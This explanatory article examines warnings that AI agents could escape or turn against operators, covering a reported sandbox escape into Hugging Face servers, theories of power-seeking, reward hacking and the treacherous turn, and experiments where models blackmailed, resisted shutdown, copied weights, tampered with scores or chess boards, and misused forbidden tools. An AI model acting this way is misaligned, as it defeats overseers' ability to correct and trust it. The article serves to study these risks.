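# Whether AI agents could turn against their operators within months of deployment

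## What does the claim say, and who makes it?

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal by using tools such as a web browser, email or a terminal (a window for typing commands to a computer). Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and waits for the next one, an agent acts, checks the result and acts again, sometimes for hours and often with nobody watching each step. Its operator is the person or organisation that runs it and may instruct or stop it. In July 2026, agents belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, escaped from a test and broke into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face. That autumn, several senior people in the field warned that agents might escape human control within six to twelve months. Many readers encountered a simpler version of the warning, that AI will soon turn against the people who run it.

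The six-to-twelve-month figure comes mainly from two people, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, and they attached it to different events.

### What Amodei and Christiano said

Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. On 12 September 2026 he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay asking the AI industry to slow down (Amodei, 2026). Looking back at the Hugging Face incident, he worried that in six to twelve months "such a swarm could be capable" of seizing the whole internet with a persistent botnet. A swarm here is a large group of agents working together, and a botnet is a network of malware-infected computers that someone other than their owners can command all at once. He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars and expected it to grow if models became more powerful without the necessary guardrails.

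Amodei's estimate applies only to "such a swarm", meaning an imagined group of agents with greater capabilities than the July ones but a similar level of misalignment, the field's word for a mismatch between what a model pursues and what its developer or operator intends. The estimate no longer applies if the next models behave better, or if companies build them more slowly, which is what he was asking for. "Could be capable" also concerns only ability, so a swarm might have the skill to seize the internet and never try. He gave no probability. The warning is still much sharper than the one he gave earlier in 2026, when he wrote only that serious risks from AI autonomy "may not be far behind" the cyber and biological ones.

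Christiano co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training technique that made ChatGPT possible. He later headed safety at the US government's main AI agency and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In November 2026, speaking in a personal capacity, he delivered the Hinton Lectures, an annual series on AI safety held in Toronto. According to the transcript he and Wiblin published, he opened with what he called his most important sentence: "there is a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years." He soon added that there is "meaningful risk even in the next six to 12 months", though he placed much of the risk later.

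He counts something as a takeover only if AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth as humans do today. Anyone who wanted to stop them, even the US president, would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. A botnet across the whole internet would be a disaster but would fall well short of this definition.

Christiano also told his audience that there is no quantitative model or reference class for such an event, so any number is a subjective opinion. He did give an estimate on a podcast that month, and the blogger thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) quotes him as putting the risk over the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%. His time frame also varies. In September he spoke of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm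 Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). In October he gave a horizon of six to eighteen months and made the claim conditional. BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”* reported him as saying there is a real chance of systems that humanity would find very hard to beat "if they wanted to escape human control". In the second Hinton Lecture he again gave six to eighteen months, this time for a takeover itself, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). The figure of six to twelve months, also his, is the shorter of two windows he used within the same week.

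Others named alongside these two made different claims. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic that September, said the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who hosts the lectures, called a 10% risk of human extinction a not unreasonable estimate, but the Semafor item gives no date for it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied to Amodei within hours. His post, reproduced in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* (Franzen, 2026), agrees that the industry should pace its progress but doesn't mention the internet or a date, so it shouldn't be counted as support for the forecast.

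The experts also disagreed with one another. Gulf News quoted John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, who thinks an AI takeover of the internet is unlikely anytime soon, largely because so few computers could host the models.

### How a worry became a forecast

Much of the coverage was careful. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic chief Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to slow down* (2026) kept the wording that AI "could be capable" of leading such a swarm. In *L'Intelligenza Artificiale potrebbe controllare Internet in 6-12 mesi* (2026), the Italian agency AgenPress told readers explicitly that the 6-12 month window was a risk scenario, not a date by which AI would take control of the internet.

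Other coverage omitted Amodei's conditions. One version of the headline for Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO issues biggest AI warning yet* read "we're 6–12 months away from AI swarming the internet". The version at the top of the article included "could", and Amodei's full sentence appeared further down, but someone who saw only the first version in search results would have read a prediction with no conditions. Amodei wrote six to twelve months, but Daily Pakistan (2026) reported that rogue agents could take over the internet "within just six months".

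Amodei wrote that a swarm with greater capabilities "but a similar level of misalignment could have caused catastrophic damage". TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* began the quotation at "A similar level of misalignment", leaving out the greater capabilities. The shortened quotation suggests that the conduct seen in July was enough to cause a catastrophe, but Amodei's point was that it wasn't enough yet.

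### Training, testing and deployment

The popular version of the claim also says that agents turn on their operators after *deployment*. That word could mislead, because no customer was using the July agents.

Developers make a model by training it, which Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes as tuning trillions of little knobs, trillions of times, against huge amounts of data (*Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*, an interview with Mounk). People understand the procedure that tunes the knobs, but not in any detail why the finished settings produce the behaviour they do. When the model misbehaves, there is no faulty line of code to correct. Soares campaigns against building superhuman AI and expects it to kill everybody, so his conclusions need separate argument, but his description of training doesn't depend on them.

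Deployment is the use of the trained model for real work. It normally leaves the model's parameters unchanged, but it gives the agent tasks, tools and permissions, and with them the opportunity to do damage.

Between the two, developers usually test a risky agent in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep it away from outside systems. The July incident began in a sandbox where OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI had deliberately reduced some safeguards to see the models' full ability, and the agents found a previously unknown flaw in the infrastructure that isolated them. Franzen reports that the main driver was a research model that OpenAI used only internally.

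Companies also use their models in-house, often before any public release. This internal deployment is already large. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure of about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work at the company at any one time in August 2026. In such cases the operator is the developer itself. Most of what Amodei and Christiano were worried about involves this setting, rather than an office assistant turning on the firm that rents it. OpenAI was both the operator and one of two victims in July, when the agents broke into Hugging Face and took over the cluster of computers that was running their evaluation, as Christiano and Wiblin recount.

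### What "turn against" can mean

"Turn against their operators" covers at least three kinds of event. An agent may do something its operator had not authorised, but cause little harm before somebody stops it. Agents may do serious harm before humans regain control of them. Or humans may never regain control.

Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, names roughly these degrees in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025): deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. The Playbook doesn't count deviation as loss of control, although it says some contained cases may be early signs of something worse. Strict loss of control is permanent and affects every nation. Bounded loss of control lies between these two degrees. Pistillo and colleagues, also at Apollo, restate it as events that could significantly affect homeland security and cause great damage or suffering,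 but that humans can contain, "albeit potentially at great cost".

A "bounded" event can be more severe than the word suggests. If a swarm put hospitals and banks out of action for a month, and governments then removed it from the world's computers at a cost of several hundred billion dollars, the event would still be bounded. Amodei's botnet seems to belong in the same class, unless "persistent" means that nobody would ever get the machines back. Christiano's takeover is strict loss of control by definition, since his test is that nobody can stop the systems.

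The Playbook acknowledges that the borders of the middle category are blurry, and some cases at both ends are hard to classify. At the upper end, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, described to Gulf News an agent that rents computing power from an outside provider and keeps running where its developer can't shut it down. If nobody ever found that agent, the loss would be permanent but not global, and Apollo's strict category requires both.

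The July break-in is a borderline case at the lower end. Amodei noted that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, so judged by its harm it looks like a deviation, though an alarming one. Yet Pistillo and colleagues count 2026 as the year of the first real-world series of bounded incidents, all from internal deployment. Their classification is defensible because their definition depends on what such events *could* do. It also means that people who agree on every fact about July can still disagree about whether AI companies have already lost control of their agents.

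The term "loss of control" is also used loosely. Pistillo and colleagues use it for cases in which people can no longer control an AI system and its effects, whether permanently or temporarily. When Christiano spoke of loss of control in September, he specified "catastrophic and irreversible". If a writer reports that loss of control has already happened and that experts fear it within a year, both statements may be true but refer to very different things.

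The verb "turn" is also open to objection, because it suggests an agent that was once on its operator's side and changed its mind. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Gulf News that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" in sandboxes with extremely lax security, and Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne blamed the Hugging Face hack on negligence. They may well be right about the cause, but Apollo's degrees are based on the damage and whether humans can contain it. An agent that sticks to a badly specified task can therefore cause a loss of control without any hostility or change of mind.

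### Two clocks

Amodei and Christiano both counted from the day they spoke. Amodei's window of six to twelve months for the arrival of a sufficiently capable swarm therefore runs from March to September 2027. Christiano's shorter window closes in November 2027 and his three-year window in November 2029. Neither forecast depends on how long a particular agent has been at work. Both men were reasoning from how fast new models improve, so the agents may not exist yet.

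"Within months of deployment" counts time from a different starting point, the date a given agent goes into service. It suggests that an agent works faithfully for a while and then stops. That could happen, for instance, because the agent accumulates notes and permissions as it works, or because something has more chances to go wrong the longer it runs. But this is a separate hypothesis, which the warnings don't include or depend on.

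Measuring by calendar date and measuring by time in service can lead to opposite conclusions about the same event. If a company first switches on a model in April 2027 and it seizes a large part of the internet that afternoon, Amodei's worry would have come true inside his window, after less than a day of service. If an agent instead runs without incident from 2027 until 2033, then does serious harm after deteriorating all along, time in service would matter a great deal, and the warnings of autumn 2026 would have been wrong about the date. The July agents are an odd case because they were under test. If service starts at public release, the internal research model had not yet entered service.

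This second clock also has no agreed starting point. A developer may use a model internally for months before releasing it to customers, so "three months after deployment" can be counted from the first internal use or from the release. Pistillo and colleagues expect the most capable systems to be used first inside the companies that develop them, and think the risk of losing control is highest there. If they are right, counting from public release leaves out the period of highest risk.

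Combining the three kinds of event with the two clocks gives six claims, and evidence for one may have no bearing on the others. For example, a rise in petty disobedience from one model to the next is little evidence that any single agent gets worse with age. The most alarming reading of the popular phrase is the claim in the bottom-left cell of the grid below. Neither Amodei nor Christiano made that claim.

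| | Months since the agent went into service | Months from today |
|---|---|---|
| **An agent disobeys** (deviation) | Records that follow the same agents over time and compare unauthorised acts per day of running, early and late | Rates of unauthorised acts across successive models, together with the number of agents at work |
| **Agents do serious harm before humans stop them** (bounded loss of control) | Incident reports that state how long the agents had been running, and whether smaller violations came first | The dates and severity of incidents, the hacking ability of new models, and the speed at which operators notice and respond |
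| **Humans cannot regain control** (strict loss of control) | Signs that agents hide their aims while they gather access over months of service | Forecasts of ability, evidence that agents could run without their operators, and an argument that they would try |

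## Why would an AI agent act against the people who run it?

Christiano spent the first of his Hinton Lectures on what motive an AI might have to act against people. In Christiano and Wiblin's transcript, he grants that conflict between people and AI is strange to expect, since people wrote these programs and ran them to get what they wanted.

Researchers have given three main reasons. Staying switched on and gaining resources help with almost any goal, so an agent may resist shutdown whatever its task. Training rewards high scores, so a model may learn to pursue scores by means its developer never wanted. A model that has acquired its own aims may behave well only until it can successfully defy its operators.

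Spider's Web's *Człowiek od OpenAI ostrzega* (2026) reports Christiano's view that AI needs only a goal to become dangerous, even if it doesn't hate people. Here, a system has a goal if it reliably picks actions that lead to some outcome and tries others when those fail. By this definition, a chess program has the goal of winning, whether or not it feels anything.

### Why shutdown conflicts with most goals

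An agent that has to book a flight can't book it once someone has switched it off, and an agent trying to prove a hard theorem could use more computers. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it a general form in 2012. Bostrom expected a wide range of intelligent agents to pursue survival and computing power because these help with so many goals, even if the agents don't value either for its own sake. This claim is called instrumental convergence. In Marvin Minsky's extreme version, an agent working on the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, converts the whole planet and everyone on it into computing resources.

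In 2019 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, dismissed fears that AI would act against the people who run it, saying they "would only be relevant in a fantasy world", according to Transformer's *Misaligned AI is no longer just theory*. Some sceptics suspect that people who worry about machines seeking power are projecting human instincts onto them. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) examined that suspicion mathematically.

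They worked with Markov decision processes. These are simplified worlds that consist of a finite list of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. A reward function attaches a number to every state, and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible. The power of a state is, roughly, how well an agent starting there could do on average across many different reward functions:

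POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state s. R(s) is the reward for s itself, which is subtracted because the agent gets it whatever it does next. γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward one step later counts compared with one now, and the fraction at the front turns the total into a per-step figure. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. A state where the agent can either stay forever or move permanently to a second state has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

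The most relevant result is about agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited run. If shutdown is a dead end and the agent could instead settle in several other states, optimal agents avoid shutdown under most reward functions. "Most" here means that if you shuffle any reward function's numbers among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour avoiding shutdown as favour accepting it.

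Suppose an agent can end up shut down or running indefinitely in room A, B or C. Its goal gives these four outcomes the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. There are 24 possible orders, and shutdown has the highest value in six of them. An optimal agent therefore avoids shutdown in the other eighteen, or three out of four. With a hundred possible outcomes, only one of them shutdown, it would avoid shutdown in 99 cases out of 100. This doesn't require anything like a fear of death, because on average across the 24 orders, the agent values shutdown as highly as each room. It usually ends up in a room because there are more rooms than ways to be shut down.

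This argument is a good answer to the charge of projecting human instincts, but it is a poor guide to what a real agent will do. The three in four is a share of possible goals, and it would be the probability that a real agent resists only if developers chose goals at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that developers don't do this. If a developer's methods succeeded 19 times out of 20 in producing an agent that put shutdown first whenever its operator asked for it, the figure would drop from 75% to 5%.

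The proof also assumes an agent that chooses perfectly in a finite world. Trained systems rarely choose perfectly, but Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to still hold. Seeking power in their sense also needn't hurt anybody. For example, an optimal agent crossing a room would tend not to smash a vase, because smashing it closes off options. They say they don't yet understand when agents that seek power end up taking it from others.

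The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024) that these theorems fall well short of showing that the agents people build would disempower humanity. Another philosopher, Dmitri Gallow, assumes for the sake of argument in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) that agents' desires are random, and asks what rational agents would then do. He finds that they would tend to keep their desires unchanged, leave less to chance and give themselves more choices later. He doesn't find a general tendency towards self-preservation or gathering resources, and he concludes that there is at best weak support for the case for catastrophe.

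Defenders can reply that the worry doesn't depend on random goals, only on developers being unable to reliably produce an agent with the right attitude to its off switch. This is hard because an agent that values continuing more than stopping has a reason to guard the switch, while one that values stopping more has a reason to provoke its operator into using it. *AI Alignment*, a talk from MIRI, which Soares now heads, lists agents with suspend buttons among the field's open technical problems. The reply seems right, but it makes the argument depend on what training produces rather than on the theorem.

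### Training rewards high scores

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and an automatic procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more common. The grader may be a person, another model or a set of software tests, but its scores never perfectly measure what the developer wants. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* described one consequence in 2016. According to Transformer's account of the case, a model in a boat-racing game earned more points by going in circles and hitting the same targets than by finishing the race. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task.

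A boat going in circles is harmless, and the trick is useless outside that game. Christiano worries about what a model learns from many different tasks. Finding out how the grading works and then satisfying the grader is a habit that helps on nearly all of them. In thezvi's paraphrase, he expects models to want high scores in training by default, especially if companies develop them quickly, and to carry that desire into the real world.

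Penalties for cheating apply only when a grader detects it, so training can still reward methods that graders usually miss. Suppose honest work on a hard task succeeds 40% of the time, and earns 1 point for success and nothing for failure. Cheating earns 1 point if it goes unnoticed and loses 1 point if it is caught. A method of cheating that graders catch half the time earns nothing on average, so training will suppress it. A method they catch one time in ten earns 0.8 on average, twice as much as honest work. Cheating and honest work earn the same at a detection rate of 30%, so training steers the model towards any method it finds below that rate, and towards honesty if it finds none.

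So penalties can work, and some press accounts of the lecture were too pessimistic. MeteoWeb's *Il rischio di un controllo da parte dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2026) said that punishment doesn't stop the cheating and only teaches models to cheat more carefully. Christiano and Wiblin's own summary, which fits the arithmetic better, says models "sometimes" learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping.

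Transformer describes an OpenAI experiment in which a model was penalized for writing in its reasoning that it intended to cheat. The model stopped writing this but kept cheating. Owain Evans presented the problem as a dilemma in his slides for the Hinton Lectures. If developers reward reasoning that looks good, the model may learn to conceal bad intentions, but if they reward only the answers, the reasoning may turn into a strange dialect.

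In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, the researcher Michael Cohen describes how an agent might go from cheating on a task to acting against its operator. During training, doing the task well and having a high number recorded nearly always go together, so the model's experience doesn't show which of the two the reward depends on. If an advanced agent comes to pursue the recorded number, its best plan may be to take control of whatever records it.

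At that point, the people who could correct the record are an obstacle to the agent. According to El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026), Christiano said such systems would prefer that everything humans rely on had been hacked or manipulated, or that fewer people were paying attention. thezvi argues that on a sufficiently difficult task, an agent's best option is to take over the grading. If that would provoke a hostile response, by this reasoning the agent does better to compromise the whole company, ideally without anyone noticing. It would then have a reason to keep extending its control to protect what it already holds.

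Each of those extensions is a further assumption, and the blogger, who finds the argument convincing, also lists ways it could fail. An agent might get its reward and have no interest in controlling anything else. It might reject the plan as too risky, or people might notice in time to reverse the damage. The July incident doesn't settle the question. Christiano and Wiblin say it followed almost the same arc as a takeover attempt but lacked two escalations, treating humans as obstacles to overcome and aiming to take over completely. Critics doubt that agents would take those steps. Christiano argues by extrapolation that they might. He told BetaKit that July and similar events had done "very small-scale harms", and that very powerful systems trained on a broader range of tasks might do irreversible ones.

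Rewarding a model also does not necessarily make it want reward. The training procedure uses the score to adjust the model's parameters, and those adjustments could leave the model with an interest in scores, in doing the work well, or in something nobody intended.

### The treacherous turn

Ajeya Cotra, who studies risks from AI, considers two of those outcomes in the podcast episode *Introduction and AI Risks Overview*. She imagines a model, Alex, that comes out of training either trying to get as much reward as it can or pursuing some other long-term goal. She argues that either motive would give Alex a reason to attempt a coup.

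An Alex with some other long-term goal might be harder to catch, because it could pass up every chance to cheat. Bostrom called this strategy the treacherous turn in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In his scenario, a model has an aim that conflicts with its developer's and extends beyond its current task. It understands its situation well enough to predict that developers would retrain it if they saw the aim. While the model is weak, it behaves well because that is the best way to protect the aim, and it defects once its chance of success is high enough.

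The more a model can achieve by obeying, the more likely a revolt must be to succeed before it becomes the better bet. Suppose obeying would achieve 20% of the model's aims, a successful revolt all of them, and a failed revolt none. Revolt is then the better bet if its chance of success is above 20%. If obeying would achieve 90% of the model's aims, that chance must be above 90%. A model whose aims differ only slightly from its operator's therefore has much less reason to revolt.

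Hiding one's aims from overseers in this way is called scheming. In his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith gave a subjective estimate of roughly 25% for the probability of scheming if developers use baseline methods to train goal-directed models sophisticated enough to scheme. He considers the argument that many different long-term aims would lead a model to behave as its trainers want during training, so training may well produce one of them. This argument has the same weakness as reading the power-seeking theorem as a probability, because counting possible aims doesn't show which ones training tends to produce.

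The economics blogger Nicholas Decker thinks the whole approach is mistaken. Astral Codex Ten's *Nicholas Decker In Hell* quotes him comparing AI safety to aviation safety, where nobody has a grand theory of why planes crash. Engineers find metal fatigue in an engine, require inspections, and move on to the next fault. He expects developers to make AI safe the same way, by testing systems and patching particular problems.

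The blog's reply is a parable in which demons enslave Decker. They are slow and mostly dumber than he is. They beat him for mistakes, and harder for trying to escape, so he learns to avoid both. Then he overhears that about ten thousand demons plan to make some ten million human slaves and give them super-strength. The demons' record of correcting his misbehaviour looks excellent, but they can't use it to predict what he will do when the humans outnumber them a thousand to one.

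The parable shows how patching can fail. Unlike metal fatigue, a model can react to inspection. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes Christiano as saying that AI systems "can become aware that they are being tested". But the parable also assumes what it needs to prove, which is that training leaves a hidden wish underneath the good conduct. Decker already wants to be free when he arrives in Hell as a grown man, and the beatings change only his conduct. Training forms a model's dispositions in the first place, and it may or may not leave such a wish.

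Good behaviour should not count as evidence that a model is scheming. Proponents of the theory predict that early, clumsy schemers should get caught, which others can check. Deception is difficult because a scheming model has to work out what its developers want, tell training apart from real use, and deceive at the right moments. Transformer points out that a single slip may lead humans to notice and retrain it. Cold Takes' *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity* expects warning signs, but says they could easily be confusing and ambiguous at a time when companies have strong incentives to keep going.

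A more basic objection is that language models hold no lasting aims. They first learn by predicting text that people wrote, so on this view an agent plays whatever character its instructions and surroundings suggest, and the character disappears when the instructions change. This is a serious problem for the treacherous turn, which requires an aim that lasts across many conversations. It matters less for score-seeking, because an agent that pursues a score for only one task still has time to break out of a sandbox. Imitation is also only the first stage of training, and reinforcement learning then selects for whatever behavior succeeds. The text that models imitate also describes many people who deceive their employers and many fictional machines that rebel.

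Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute, gives a different answer in *How Friendly AI Will Become Deadly*, an interview with Shapira. He expects the next generation of AI to be much less friendly than today's models seem to be. However, his research concerns "brain-like" AI, which he treats as a successor to current language models. If he is right, the friendly behavior of current agents is poor evidence of how that successor will behave, but his argument gives little reason to expect current agents to turn against their operators.

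### What the arguments imply about timing

None of these arguments supports a timescale of a few months in particular. Turner and colleagues state explicitly that they make no claim about when large-scale power-seeking might become plausible. If agents resist shutdown because it interferes with their tasks, the conflict arises when someone tries to shut them down, which could be in an agent's first hour or its third year.

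If agents seek scores, they learn the habit in training, so misconduct should appear before release and from the first day of deployment. Most of it should occur on hard tasks with a score in view, because cheating gains more when honest work often fails. In the example above, honest work succeeded only 40% of the time, and cheating raised the expected score at any detection rate below 30%. Where honest work succeeds 90% of the time, cheating raises the expected score only if graders catch less than 5% of it. On any given task, an agent should be no more likely to cheat in its sixth month than on its first day, unless its notes, permissions or surroundings have changed. Experiments are needed to find out whether long runs do change agents.

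A constant risk can look like one that develops over time. Suppose each agent has a constant 1 in 10,000 chance per day of doing something seriously unauthorised. One agent has about a 1% chance of doing so in its first hundred days. A company running 30,000 agents, as Anthropic does, would average about three such acts a day. Someone who watched only one agent and saw it misbehave after four months might well conclude that it had turned against its operators.

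In a treacherous turn, whether a model defects depends on its chance of success, so time in service matters only as far as it changes that chance. A more capable model, more copies of it or wider permissions would raise the chance, and better monitoring would lower it. A model that was strong enough when deployed could defect at once, while a weaker one might never do so. Months of good behaviour are weak reassurance, because a model waiting for its chance would behave as well as a loyal one. The prospect of replacement might lead a model to act sooner. Companies release new models every few months, and a model that expected a successor with different aims might act despite poor odds because waiting would lose it the opportunity. This comes closest to a deadline of months, though the deadline would depend on the company's release schedule.

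Christiano instead bases his dates on how fast models improve. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Paul Christiano* (2026) that the chance of superintelligence within a year is perhaps one in three if developers don't slow down, and that humans would quite likely lose control at some point during such a rapid advance. If the same advance took five years, only his dates would change, not his arguments about motive.

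## What have laboratory experiments found?

If agents tend to resist shutdown, cheat graders or act against an employer, some of them should do so in staged scenarios where nobody gets hurt, so researchers have built many of these. Typically they give a model a job, some simulated tools and a forbidden shortcut, and count how often it takes the shortcut. Models have done so often enough to attract news coverage. But the count is good evidence about agents at real work only if researchers can rule out more mundane explanations and the model would behave the same way outside the laboratory.

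### Blackmail under threat of replacement

The best-known scenario comes from *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), in which Anthropic tested 16 major models. In the scenario, a model working as an assistant at a fictional company faces replacement. It finds evidence in the company's email that an employee who may obstruct it is having an affair with a colleague. Some models blackmailed the employee over the affair.

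Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, object to the method. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and they say they want better experiments because they take the risk seriously. By their account, Anthropic acknowledges in its supplementary material that the scenario ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. The result shows that models can produce blackmail, but it is little evidence of how often they would do so in an office where they could also complain to a manager or do nothing.

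*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) adds that the models sometimes justified their actions by citing the company's interests rather than their own survival. A model that reasons this way may simply have solved the problem it faced in the only way available.

Summerfield and colleagues think designers of AI experiments can make the same mistake as the trainers of Nim, a chimp whom the psychologist Herb Terrace tried to teach sign language in the 1970s. After watching hours of video, Terrace realised that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim to make the right signs. Summerfield and colleagues mention the story that GPT-4 hired a worker through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a puzzle meant to keep bots out. People who repeat the story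 often omit that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model.

They also raise the objection that a language model may only be playing a role, as an actor can play a gangster without being one. But an agent that plays a blackmailer while working at a real company would actually send the threatening email.

Anthropic's researchers thought the artificial setting might have made their figures too low, because a model may misbehave less when it detects signs of a test. Later experiments have examined this directly.

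### Refusing to shut down

In a simpler test in 2025, Palisade Research gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through to shut themselves down. According to Summerfield and colleagues, some models overwrote the shutdown command, in some cases despite an explicit instruction not to.

They object that the model has received two conflicting instructions, to solve the problems and to stop. They suggest testing the same conflict in a harmless scenario. For example, a researcher could tell a model to recommend one dessert, also tell it that another dessert is better, and see whether it wavers. If it wavers just as much, the shutdown result may show only that models handle contradictory instructions badly.

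A team at Google DeepMind tested the idea in Palisade's own environment. After reading Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning, the team concluded in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* that the model was making a misguided attempt to finish what it took to be its main goal. When the team added to the prompt that complying with shutdown took priority, the model stopped resisting. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, published a one-week replication that also pointed to a mundane cause. Its author didn't try other ways of shutting the model down.

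This is strong evidence against a drive to survive that overrides clear instructions, at least for that model in that environment. It is still consistent with a narrow form of instrumental convergence, in which the model resists shutdown only to finish its current task. Clear wording solved the problem only because somebody thought to add it and the model obeyed. An operator who tells an agent to finish a job, but forgets to say that a stop order takes priority, is giving it roughly the same instructions as Palisade's prompt.

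The replication paper proposes a harder test that would keep the clarified instructions but raise the stakes or make the shutdown look like a system fault. If resistance to shutdown returned, ambiguity in the instructions would no longer be enough to explain it.

Yang, in *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* (2026), points to newer findings that would also be hard to explain as ambiguity. Models protected *other* models from shutdown by inflating their scores, tampering with the shutdown mechanism or copying their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), often without an explicit incentive. Another model's shutdown needn't interrupt the agent's own task, so if the findings hold up, task completion can't fully explain the behaviour. Yang's own contribution is to sort such behaviours into three stages, with blackmail in the middle, but this classification doesn't show that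 models progress from one stage to the next.

### Forbidden tools under pressure

In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) used AI models to generate 979 scenarios and had people review them. They ran each scenario under six kinds of pressure, including deadlines, financial losses and threats to the agent itself, for a total of 5,874 tasks. The scenarios cover hacking, biological and chemical dangers, and "self-proliferation", which includes an AI system copying itself.

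In every task the agent has a safe tool and a forbidden one. It is told that either would do the job and warned about the harm the forbidden one would cause. The safe tool then fails every time, with an error message attributing the failure to the underlying system, not the agent's request. If the agent hasn't yet used the forbidden tool, it receives up to twelve messages, each more urgent than the last and many from more senior people. The score is the share of scenarios in which the agent uses the forbidden tool at any point.

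Under full pressure, the models' scores for misusing forbidden tools averaged 46.9%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's reached 79.0%. Without pressure, most models scored low, including OpenAI's o3 at about 2.2%, but Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, scored about 57.8%. The models identified the forbidden tools as unsafe more than 99% of the time, so ignorance doesn't explain the misuse.

In some ways, the most informative result came from renaming forbidden tools. OpenAI's o4-mini used them in 15.8% of scenarios when they had alarming names, such as one about forcing an escalation of privileges, and in 59.3% when they had bland names, such as one about enabling direct access to logs. The tools' functions and the warnings stayed the same, so the comparison is hard to dismiss. It suggests that much of the model's caution depended on how a tool's name sounded.

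The comparison between pressure and no pressure is harder to interpret, because an agent under no pressure has up to 12 turns in which to misbehave, while one under full pressure has up to 156. If the agent gives up on the task, it receives the next message and has to decide again. If pressure had no effect and an agent had a fixed 5% chance of using the forbidden tool at each of the 13 levels, including the one without pressure, it would still use the tool in about 49% of scenarios (1 − 0.95¹³ ≈ 0.49). Repetition alone could therefore raise a score from 5% to slightly above the reported average.

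Pressure probably matters, because Sehwag and colleagues also found a high rate of misuse immediately after it began. A run with twelve neutral reminders in place of the urgent messages would show how much of the increase the pressure causes. The scenarios also let an agent only break the rule or fail, so the score doesn't measure how often it would cheat when waiting or asking for help might work.

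The University of Maryland's *Study: Future AI Needs Stronger Safeguards* reports that, in a simulation, agents sometimes copied their code onto private computers around the world. Furong Huang, one of the researchers, compares current AI to a child who plays disturbingly with a toy gun and might act dangerously with a real one. That may be right, but a simulation alone can't establish that agents would behave the same way with real tools.

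### Does cheating in training spread?

In the experiments described so far, the scenario prompted the misconduct. Other experiments test whether training can produce it, and in particular whether a model that learns to cheat for a score also becomes worse in other ways. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that such cheating during training, known as reward hacking, had led to broader misalignment. If this happens easily, a fault that developers often treat as a nuisance could lead to the conduct they fear most.

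Uuk and colleagues discuss two earlier experiments. In 2024, Denison and colleagues trained models in a series of environments that were progressively easier to game. Some models then rewrote their own reward function without being trained to. This happened in less than 1% of cases, but neither retraining the models against gaming nor training them to be harmless eliminated it. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models further on a narrow subject and found that they misbehaved on many others. Uuk and colleagues are less sure about that result, because some of the behaviour might be random or inconsistent rather than evidence of a new goal.

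These results depend on what a model encounters in training. Researchers who later ran some of Anthropic's tests on OpenAI models during training found no misaligned behaviour. But those models had rarely succeeded at reward hacking, the supposed cause of the misalignment, so the finding is reassuring about those models without contradicting Anthropic's.

Some models cheat without being trained to. In a 2025 experiment by Bondarenko and colleagues, models played chess against Stockfish, a very strong program. Summerfield and colleagues report that o3 tried to rewrite the board position in 74% of its games, and DeepSeek R1 in 8%. They accept the finding for o3, but object that Bondarenko's team also counted some unexpected moves as hacks because the model might have been trying to confuse its opponent. They argue that it might just have played badly.

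### Models that recognise a test

In any of these experiments, a model may detect that the scenario is staged. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and it can make a test misleading even if the scoring is perfect.

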